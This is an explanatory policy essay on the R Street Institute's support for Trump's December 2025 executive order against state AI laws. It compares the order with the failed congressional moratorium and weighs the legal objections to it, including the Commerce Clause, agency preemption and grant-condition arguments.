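# The R Street Institute's support for Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

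## From the failed moratorium to the executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that have them. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing such laws. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that had campaigned for the ban, welcomed the order as a stopgap until Congress acts. Opponents said that overriding state law is a job for Congress, not the president.

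Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street on 1 June 2012, according to its *About R Street* page. Its stated mission is to support "free markets and limited, effective government". Adam Thierer, its best-known voice on AI, is a resident senior fellow on the technology team. He joined in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to R Street's *Adam Thierer* profile. In its *Impact Report 2025*, R Street takes credit for "originating the idea of an AI moratorium" and reports working on both congressional and executive efforts to override state AI laws, so it judged the order as a participant in those efforts.

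R Street posts its annual tax filings, but its About page doesn't name its donors. Its policy is to take no government funding, though it borrowed under the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal pandemic loan scheme, in 2020. The filings show revenue of $15.1 million in 2024, 99.2% of it from contributions, according to ProPublica's *R Street Institute* page. Google lists R Street among the groups that received the most substantial contributions from its US policy team in 2025, but doesn't give amounts. That list has hundreds of names, including the National Conference of State Legislatures, which argued against the moratorium, so being on it is weak evidence of a group's position.

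### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Its basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a question-and-answer guide, Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain that federal law prevails when a state law conflicts with it or when Congress means to occupy a whole field. Congress can also preempt state law explicitly, which is called express preemption. It did so in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. If a statute's wording is ambiguous, courts may presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers.

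The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders. A president can tell federal officials how to use their powers, but the power to set aside a state statute must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The exceptions are narrow and mostly concern foreign affairs. Agencies can preempt state law when a statute gives them the authority. For example, federal standards for medical devices override differing state requirements because Congress provided for that. An agency without such a statute can publish its opinion of a state law, but the state can keep enforcing that law.

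Congress can preempt state laws without replacing them with federal rules. It considered doing so in 2025, though this kind of preemption is uncommon, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) points out.

### The moratorium in Congress

The moratorium started as one subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that the House passed on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The bill broadly defined an automated decision system as any computational process, even plain data analytics, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. Software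 that ranks job applicants would probably have qualified.

Hung (2026) quotes the original wording, which covered laws "regulating" AI and did not mention interstate commerce. House Republicans added the reference to interstate commerce late, along with an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the changes would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

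The most important exception covered generally applicable laws, meaning laws that cover conduct whatever the technology. A state could still impose requirements on design, performance, data handling or liability if they applied in the same way to non-AI systems with comparable functions. In Frazier and Thierer's example, California's general privacy act would have stayed enforceable, but an amendment to such an act that required impact assessments only from companies using AI could have become unenforceable. States could also have kept laws whose primary purpose and effect was to ease the deployment of AI, and cost-based fees that treated AI like comparable technology. Frazier and Thierer expected that the terms "regulating" and "comparable functions" might lead to litigation, since the bill defined neither.

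Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because senators cannot filibuster one, so it could pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to provisions extraneous to the budget. The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended it in committee as "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. That connection to the budget was weak, so the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, sought a stronger one by tying the moratorium to broadband funding.

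The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion grant program that Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law to extend high-speed internet. The committee published its first text on 5 June. The version that went forward added $500 million to BEAD and required states that accepted any of the new money to refrain from enforcing AI laws for ten years. After the committee specified that this condition would not apply to all of BEAD, the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

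The text may not have supported that assurance. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed to a clause on "deobligation", the withdrawal of money that the government has already committed. The clause would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state in breach, and it did not limit those funds to the new $500 million. A state that accepted some of the new money and later broke the condition, even by accident, could have lost its share of the older $42.45 billion as well. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, read the text the same way in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* and noted that the new money came to 1.2% of the old. Cruz maintained that only the $500 million was at stake. In a second memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote that a court would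 most likely, though not certainly, adopt the wider reading. On the text they quote, that reading looks stronger than Cruz's.

The link to broadband funding also divided Republicans. Axios (2025) reported that some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, and some thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's critics, with the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association in favor. Even the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, opposed it.

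Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, held out longest. She wanted to be sure that her state's 2024 law against the unauthorized cloning of musicians' voices with AI would survive. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium's term to five years and kept the condition on the $500 million. It also let states keep enforcing several types of generally applicable law, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, provided that these laws addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Institute for Law & AI warned that this qualifier would lead to lawsuits and might not protect the laws Blackburn had in mind. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, disagreed and thought the wider exemption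 made those laws more likely to survive. Thierer supported the deal as "a much-needed measure".

Blackburn signaled support on Sunday, 29 June, but withdrew it late on Monday, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 4:24 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July, the Senate adopted her amendment to strike the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator to vote against it (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Since all hundred senators voted, Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. The tally is therefore a poor guide to how many senators disliked the idea, as most of those who liked it had presumably concluded that it was lost. Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, blamed the defeat on "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans, in a press report that R Street excerpts under the title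 *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed taking broadband funding away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. Republican lawmakers revived the ban itself in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said on 17 November that Republican leaders wanted to put the ban into the annual defense bill. Trump endorsed the plan the next day and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", whether in that bill or a separate one. "Patchwork" is the supporters' usual word for differing state laws that a company operating nationwide must obey all at once. By then the news site FedScoop had seen a leaked draft of an executive order that included a litigation task force and funding restrictions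 for states with "onerous" AI laws. Both remained in the order that Trump signed three weeks later, when Congress had still not passed a ban.

### What the order requires

The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the Federal Register, has nine short sections. In the first, Trump makes three complaints about state regulation: the patchwork of laws is hard on start-ups, some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and some laws reach beyond state borders. His example of bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Section 2, a single sentence, sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Because the order does not define "onerous", officials have to measure state laws against that sentence when they apply the later sections.

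Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to establish an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated. The task force can therefore target a state law because it conflicts with Trump's policy, but the government needs an independent legal ground to win.

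Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify onerous laws and those that the task force should take up. At a minimum, it had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It could also list state laws that promote innovation.

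Section 5 gave the Commerce Department until the same March date to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds were left over after the administration cut the cost of the broadband build-out. Every other agency must review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may require states either to enact no conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. The order sets no deadline for this review and does not require agencies to impose the condition.

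The order also directs two independent commissions to act. Within 90 days of the Commerce evaluation, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The deadline would be 9 June 2026 if Commerce published on its last permitted day. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until 11 March to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI, including when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a company illegally deceives its customers if it alters accurate output to satisfy a state. Only the FCC's proceeding could end in an ordinary preemptive rule, provided the FCC has the statutory power to make one.

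Section 8 deals with Congress. Two White House officials, the president's adviser on AI and crypto and his chief aide for science and technology, must draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws, again with no deadline. Under section 8(b) they may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on:

- child safety protections
- AI compute and data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms"
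- state governments' own procurement and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

As written, this list limits only the recommendation to Congress. Sections 3 to 5 contain no matching exemption, so the text does not bar the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. The closing section adds the standard requirements that agencies act consistently with applicable law and within available appropriations.

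### The order and the moratorium compared

| | The moratorium | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Provision of a bill, which would have become a federal statute | Presidential directive to federal agencies |
| Direct effect on state law | Bar on enforcing AI-specific laws; in the Senate versions, for states that took the new BEAD money | None |
| Duration | Ten years, or five under the Blackburn-Cruz compromise | No end date, but any president can revoke it |
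| Exemptions | Generally applicable laws and laws easing AI deployment; the House added criminal penalties, the compromise a list including child safety and likeness | Child safety, data center infrastructure and state procurement, only in the recommendation to Congress |
| Broadband money | None in the House text; $500 million in new BEAD funds in the Senate's, with a dispute over the other $42.45 billion | Existing non-deployment BEAD funds, for states whose laws Commerce identifies as onerous |

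Colorado's law shows how the moratorium and the order differ in practice. The state enacted it in May 2024 to require risk assessments and transparency for AI in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. If the House text had become law with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, Colorado could almost certainly not have enforced those requirements until July 2035. Bullock and Arnold thought that private parties could probably have sued to enforce the Senate's version, so companies might not have needed the federal government's help. Trump's order did not change the Colorado statute, and under section 9 companies cannot sue to enforce the order. To stop Colorado from applying its law, the administration would have to win a lawsuit, obtain a valid preemptive rule or an act of Congress, or get the state to give way by withholding grant money.

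## R Street's case for the order

R Street was arguing for federal limits on state AI laws eighteen months before Trump signed the order. On 29 May 2024, it published Adam Thierer's essay *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Thierer argued that Congress should pause AI regulation, rather than the AI development that some critics wanted to pause, because federal and state legislators were considering more than 700 AI proposals.

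### The learning period moratorium

Under Thierer's proposal, Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, forbid new licensing schemes, rule out open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. He expected this to give developers "breathing space", especially small firms and open-source projects, and to let policymakers test their predictions about AI before writing rules based on them. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would apply to AI in the meantime.

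Thierer wanted exceptions for fields that states have traditionally run, including education, insurance and law enforcement. He admitted that the boundary would be hard to draw, because AI affects almost every field. If a national framework proved impossible, he wanted the states to agree on light common rules, perhaps through multistate compacts. He did not suggest that a president act alone against state laws.

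Thierer modeled his moratorium on two earlier statutes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, at first for three years, according to the press report *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of human spaceflight. Both differed from his moratorium, which would have covered every level of government and most uses of AI, whereas the 1998 act dealt only with taxes and the 2004 act restrained federal agencies. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause runs until 2028, as Thierer (2025) noted in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*.

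In those comments, which he sent to a House working group in April 2025, Thierer said he would prefer Congress to preempt state barriers comprehensively. If it could not agree on how far to go, a moratorium offered "a way out of this predicament". He then wanted the pause to cover new federal rules as well as state ones. The House moratorium restrained only states and localities, but he endorsed it on 21 May, the day before the House passed it, in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*. He said there that Congress could enact further AI rules of its own. His argument had shifted from whether anyone should regulate AI yet towards which level of government should do it.

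### From interstate commerce to China

Thierer made the argument most fully on 18 September 2025, after the moratorium's defeat, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, submitted to a House Judiciary subcommittee. He starts from the Constitution, which gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce. Companies offer the same AI services across the country, and those services tend to improve as more people use them, so state rules that split up the market could make them worse and more expensive.

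R Street also argues that companies will follow the strictest large state. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, explained the reasoning when he testified alongside Thierer. In the hearing transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Frazier compares AI developers with pork farmers. Farmers can afford to build new pens to satisfy California, but training a second frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) for a single state is "a billion dollar undertaking". A developer would train one model to California's rules and sell it everywhere, so Californian legislators would be making policy for people who can't vote them out. In his May testimony, Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect" of European Union rules on companies elsewhere.

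This partly conflicts with the complaint about a patchwork. If every company follows California, they all face one national rule, though a strict one that most Americans had no say in. A patchwork is costly when state laws differ in ways that no single strict standard can satisfy. Thierer does have evidence of such differences, since state bills define "high risk" AI, and even "artificial intelligence", differently. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked at the hearing how a company with one model could cope if several states each required different tests. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University who opposed broad preemption, conceded that this would be "very challenging".

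Thierer expects small firms to suffer most, because a start-up has far less money than a large company but must do much of the same legal work. Frazier cited a figure from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, that a firm with about $55,000 a month to work with might pay $6,000 in outside legal fees to change its privacy policy. That cost comes from privacy law, but AI rules that require legal review would plausibly burden small firms in the same way. But one start-up, Bria AI, told the subcommittee that a moratorium would remove rules that young companies need to raise capital and win customers' trust.

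Finally, R Street argues that higher costs and lower investment would help China catch up. Thierer's main evidence is Europe. He told the subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American and only two were European. (R Street's summary, *Testimony in Review*, wrongly describes them as AI companies.) He blames European regulators for treating innovators as "guilty until proven innocent", and credits Congress and the Clinton administration with letting the American internet be "born free" in the 1990s.

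This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides regulation, including their capital markets, and Thierer gave no estimate of how far state AI laws would slow American developers. Richards also disputed the history, saying that states regulated the internet while Silicon Valley grew, with laws on data breaches, website privacy policies and facial recognition. Representative Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat, pointed out that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in her state, which supporters of preemption complain about most. This evidence suggests that a good deal of state regulation is compatible with American leadership in technology, though it doesn't show that state rules on frontier models would be harmless.

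### Federalism and the scope of preemption

Defenders of state AI laws usually argue that states are "laboratories of democracy", an idea that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis. States try different laws, and Congress can later copy what works. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, made this argument at the hearing. He said that "federalism is a patchwork", and that it would have made no sense to wipe out state laws on child labor or pollution before Congress had passed national ones.

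Thierer replies in his written testimony that states can't serve as laboratories when one or two large states set the rules for everyone. He cites a 1997 article by the legal scholar Dan Burk, who argued that if online services all follow the strictest state's rules, no other state can experiment with lighter regulation. Montana, for example, has passed a "right to compute" law protecting people's access to computing resources. If developers build their models to comply with California's rules, Montanans will get the same models as Californians, and nobody will learn how the lighter approach would have turned out.

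That seems right for rules that change the model itself. It is much less convincing for rules on how a school or hospital uses AI, because the state next door can choose differently and compare the results. Thierer accepts roughly this distinction. He wants the federal government to oversee the development of AI and the states to police harmful uses within their borders, mostly after the fact and under generally applicable laws. States would also keep control of AI in policing, schools and elections. If Congress chose preemption over another moratorium, he recommended that it:

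- expressly preempt state regulation of frontier models and the labs that build them, and leave their safety and security to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- preempt state laws that try to prevent algorithmic discrimination by requiring AI audits or impact assessments, so that any such requirements come from federal law
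- have NIST and CAISI run a standing working group on other conflicts between federal and state policy, for example to agree on common definitions for child safety rules

Thierer defends the first measure by arguing that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. His argument depends on federal agencies having the staff to do the job. Lofgren said that Congress relies heavily on NIST but that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had "eviscerated" the agency. Thierer did propose giving NIST and CAISI more authority and funding, and he was open to "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements.

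The second measure fits his own distinction less well. Requiring employers to assess whether their hiring software discriminates regulates the use of AI, which Thierer otherwise leaves to the states. He objects to this requirement because it applies before anyone has been harmed. Richards also distinguished between building AI and deploying it, but he left employment discrimination to the states. So the two could probably agree on rules for training models and still disagree about a law like Colorado's.

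### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act sets a standard of "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* (2026). It applies to developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to hire them.

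Suppose a small company sells software for ranking job applicants to employers in every state. In Colorado, it has to determine whether a ranking is a substantial factor in hiring, document the risk of discrimination, and be ready to show that it took reasonable care. In his April 2025 comments, Thierer complains that terms like these are open-ended and that other states' bills define them inconsistently. The company might have to repeat this work in each state that passed such a law, and wait for officials to interpret each law. He wants Colorado to rely on existing anti-discrimination law instead, and to act against the company or its customers if the software discriminated.

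Thierer's strongest support comes from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the act. Polis worried that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and that a patchwork of such laws would "tamper innovation and deter competition". He asked Congress for "a needed cohesive federal approach". In 2025 he endorsed a federal moratorium, and Colorado legislators voted to delay the act. Thierer cites the delay as proof that the law was costly and confusing, though Raskin could just as well use it to show that a state can correct its own mistakes.

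Polis's worries are good evidence that compliance is a burden, since he had reason to defend a law he had signed. But the act is a poor example of one state governing the others. The software company could do Colorado's paperwork for its Colorado customers and carry on as before elsewhere, unless it had to change the software itself. A better example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to regulate frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Polis was also asking Congress to act, so his statements support R Street's preferred remedy more than they support an executive order.

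### R Street's statement of 11 December

In his September testimony, Thierer wrote that the FTC and the Justice Department might help investigate state AI laws that could violate the dormant Commerce Clause. But when the White House was considering the order, he told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that executive authority "can only be stretched so far" and that executive orders "only last as long as administrations do" (*White House considers order to preempt state AI laws*, excerpted by R Street). Shortly before the signing, he called Congress a "dysfunctional mess" in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* and said that the White House would now "push the envelope".

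R Street's response to the signed order, *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, has no byline, though much of it follows Thierer's testimony. R Street writes that "President Trump is correct" that state mandates threaten to become confusing and costly, particularly for smaller innovators. It presents the order as an attempt to do what the administration can in the short term, and calls it "a welcome development". It objects to state laws over cost, conflict and reach beyond state borders, and does not repeat Trump's charge that Colorado's law forces ideological bias into AI models.

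R Street's central claim is that, until Congress acts, the order "can at least put some partial guardrails on excessive state regulation". This claim is modest, and would arguably be true even if only a few legislatures dropped or narrowed their bills to avoid a conflict with the federal government. R Street doesn't predict that the administration will win its lawsuits or that states will repeal their laws.

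R Street also thinks that public complaints about AI rules "can serve as the starting point" for the AI Litigation Task Force. In the summer of 2025, the Justice Department and the National Economic Council, a White House office, asked the public to identify state laws with significant adverse effects on the national economy or interstate commerce. The replies included many complaints about existing and proposed AI rules. These could help the task force find targets quickly, but the public was asked about economic harm, which a law can cause without being unlawful.

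R Street responds to concerns about a federal takeover by saying that the order is not "the nationalization of all AI policy". It writes that states can still pass and enforce generally applicable laws, including consumer protection and civil rights laws. That is a reasonable reading of an order aimed at state AI laws, though the order, unlike the moratorium, doesn't say so. R Street also points to the limits on preemption for child safety and data centers, which it correctly describes as applying to the recommendation to Congress. The leaked draft lacked these limits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

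The statement has three caveats. The main one is that Congress must eventually "assert its constitutional authority" over interstate AI commerce and settle which responsibilities belong to the states. R Street also warns federal agencies not to use the process to expand their powers "without clear statutory authorization from Congress". It says the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration already overregulate AI or autonomous systems. Finally, it says the task force and the agencies must not "impose any new obligations on state and local governments".

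The last two caveats, if applied to the order, would rule out parts of it or at least restrict them a lot. The FCC could not adopt its disclosure standard without clear authority from Congress, and a state that signed a non-enforcement agreement to get a grant would take on a new obligation. R Street doesn't apply its caveats to either provision. It mentions the FCC's role only in general terms, and it mentions the threat to states' broadband money without approving or criticizing it.

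## The case against overriding state laws by executive action

Critics' first objection to the order is usually legal. The Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI laws by executive order, and Congress has not delegated any, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

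R Street doesn't dispute this, and presents the order as a way to discourage excessive state laws until Congress legislates. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the order doesn't claim to preempt anything and only instructs federal officials. The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that the instructions are unlawful. A failed bill leaves federal law as it was, so Congress's refusal to pass the moratorium did not bar the Justice Department from suing. Without the moratorium, the administration had to find its legal grounds in the Constitution or in statutes Congress wrote for other purposes.

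Some of these critics want Congress to preempt state AI laws. In *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, calls for a federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), mostly agrees that a single federal solution would be better, but compares executive orders to office memos.

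Others oppose broad preemption whether it comes from Congress or the president. Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, told Congress that preempting state AI laws at this stage would be "a huge mistake". Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the House moratorium strained constitutional limits even as an act of Congress, because it would have blocked state laws even where they didn't conflict with federal ones.

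### The dormant Commerce Clause

David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser at the time of the order, suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws through its authority over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Congress could use its commerce power as Sacks described. But unless Congress legislates, the administration has to persuade a court that a particular state law goes too far.

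Courts strike down most laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, but few state AI laws do that. For neutral laws, courts use a balancing test from the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a law survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California, which imports most of its pork, had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. The producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere. The justices unanimously refused, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains. This weakens R Street's argument about the "Sacramento Effect", because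 California's influence on companies elsewhere doesn't by itself make a law unconstitutional.

The producers came closer to winning under *Pike*. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh such burdens against local benefits, but only four held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a burden but didn't think a court could weigh it against California's moral objection to the pork.

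Bullock expects courts to uphold the state laws that supporters of preemption complain about most often, including New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the safety of frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which set out the Commerce Clause theory in September 2025, argues that such laws are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, which courts will probably leave to New York's legislators.

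Supporters are more optimistic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a positive step" that might revive the Commerce Clause as a limit on state technology rules. *Ross* leaves some room for their argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for four justices, saw no substantial burden partly because producers could keep California's pork separate from the rest. If Frazier is right about the cost of training a second frontier model, AI developers can't make a separate version for one state. The court also left open how to treat state laws that impose conflicting requirements, the strictest form of the patchwork complaint.

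*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that a patchwork of state laws burdens online companies less than it did in the 1990s because they can now detect where a user is and change features state by state. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though that was a First Amendment case.

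Location tools would help with a disclosure notice or an age check, but not with a law about how a company trains its model. A *Pike* challenge would therefore have its best chance against a law about training, or against two states' laws that a company could not obey at the same time. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier models, is a poor target because it requires developers to write the kind of safety protocols that Bullock says every frontier developer already publishes.

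Techdirt warns that if the administration wins in court, a broad Commerce Clause precedent could also invalidate state laws on age verification and social media, including those that Republican states have passed.

### Federal agencies and the First Amendment

The order's second method is preemption through federal agencies, starting with the FTC and its ban on deception. Bullock, who thinks Colorado's AI Act is "a pretty bad law", can find no case of the FTC using that ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The order treats altering truthful output to comply with a state law as deceptive. Bullock thinks this misreads Colorado's act, which prohibits only "unlawful" differential treatment and does not appear to require any untruthful output. Under FTC precedents, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material.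 If a company adjusts its software's ranking of job applicants to avoid unlawful discrimination, and tells employers that it has done so, it does not seem to have deceived anyone.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a market-oriented research group, reached a similar conclusion. It knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both it and the FTC Act, and courts have not held that the act occupies the whole field of consumer protection. In its proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC wrote that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That could be said of any state law, so the FTC still needs to show a conflict.

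The FCC has an even weaker claim. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and AI isn't one. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to stretch the act over state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts are also less receptive to such attempts now that the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. R Street's own caveat about statutory authority makes this criticism hard for R Street to dispute. *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Gibson Dunn, found a legal basis for broad preemption unlikely and advised companies to plan on complying with state laws.

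First Amendment claims are more promising, because the amendment binds the states without action by Congress or an agency. A company can argue that a state compels speech when it requires disclosures or dictates what a model may output. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's act on free speech and Commerce Clause grounds, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Masnick notes that courts have mostly used the First Amendment to strike down state internet laws. The Cato Institute agrees that some state AI laws raise free speech problems, but urged the FTC to show restraint. EFF (2026), a digital rights group commenting jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, went further, arguing that the FTC would itself violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough.

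The Brennan Center replies that nearly all state AI laws are probably legally sound, since a wealthy industry has had every chance to sue. This is weak evidence, because companies may not bother to challenge a law that isn't yet in force or costs them little, and xAI did sue over Colorado's act before it took effect.

### Conditions on federal grants

Bullock considers the funding threat the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. BEAD's non-deployment money may exceed $21 billion. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD funds among the states, and the statute does not appear to let the Commerce Department withhold them over unrelated policies. Under the Constitution's Spending Clause, grant conditions must also be clear and related to the program's purpose. For this connection, the order relies on the claim that fragmented AI regulation could undermine broadband deployment.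 Bullock finds that "hard to take seriously" because it is difficult to see how a transparency rule for AI developers would stop companies from laying cable.

States have won a similar case. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement, and a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the condition exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary and violated the Spending Clause. But BEAD's statute is more favorable to the government. It exempts BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for claims of arbitrary action, and lets courts overturn them only for something like fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this standard doesn't cover decisions outside the Commerce Department's authority, though Bullock describes that exception as narrow.

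The order's other funding provision covers discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly trillion dollars a year that the federal government gives to state and local governments. Some of those programs may let agencies refuse a state for almost any reason. Supporters can fairly point out that the order directs agencies to determine which conditions they may impose, and limits the BEAD restriction to what federal law allows. If agencies take that limit seriously, very little of the threat to states' funding could remain.

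### Democratic and policy objections

Many critics would object to a president pursuing by other means a policy the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop, even if every lawsuit and grant condition were lawful. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), the administration acted after Republican leaders in Congress "failed to go along with its plan". R Street responds that the order is temporary and Congress should still decide, but the order has no end date.

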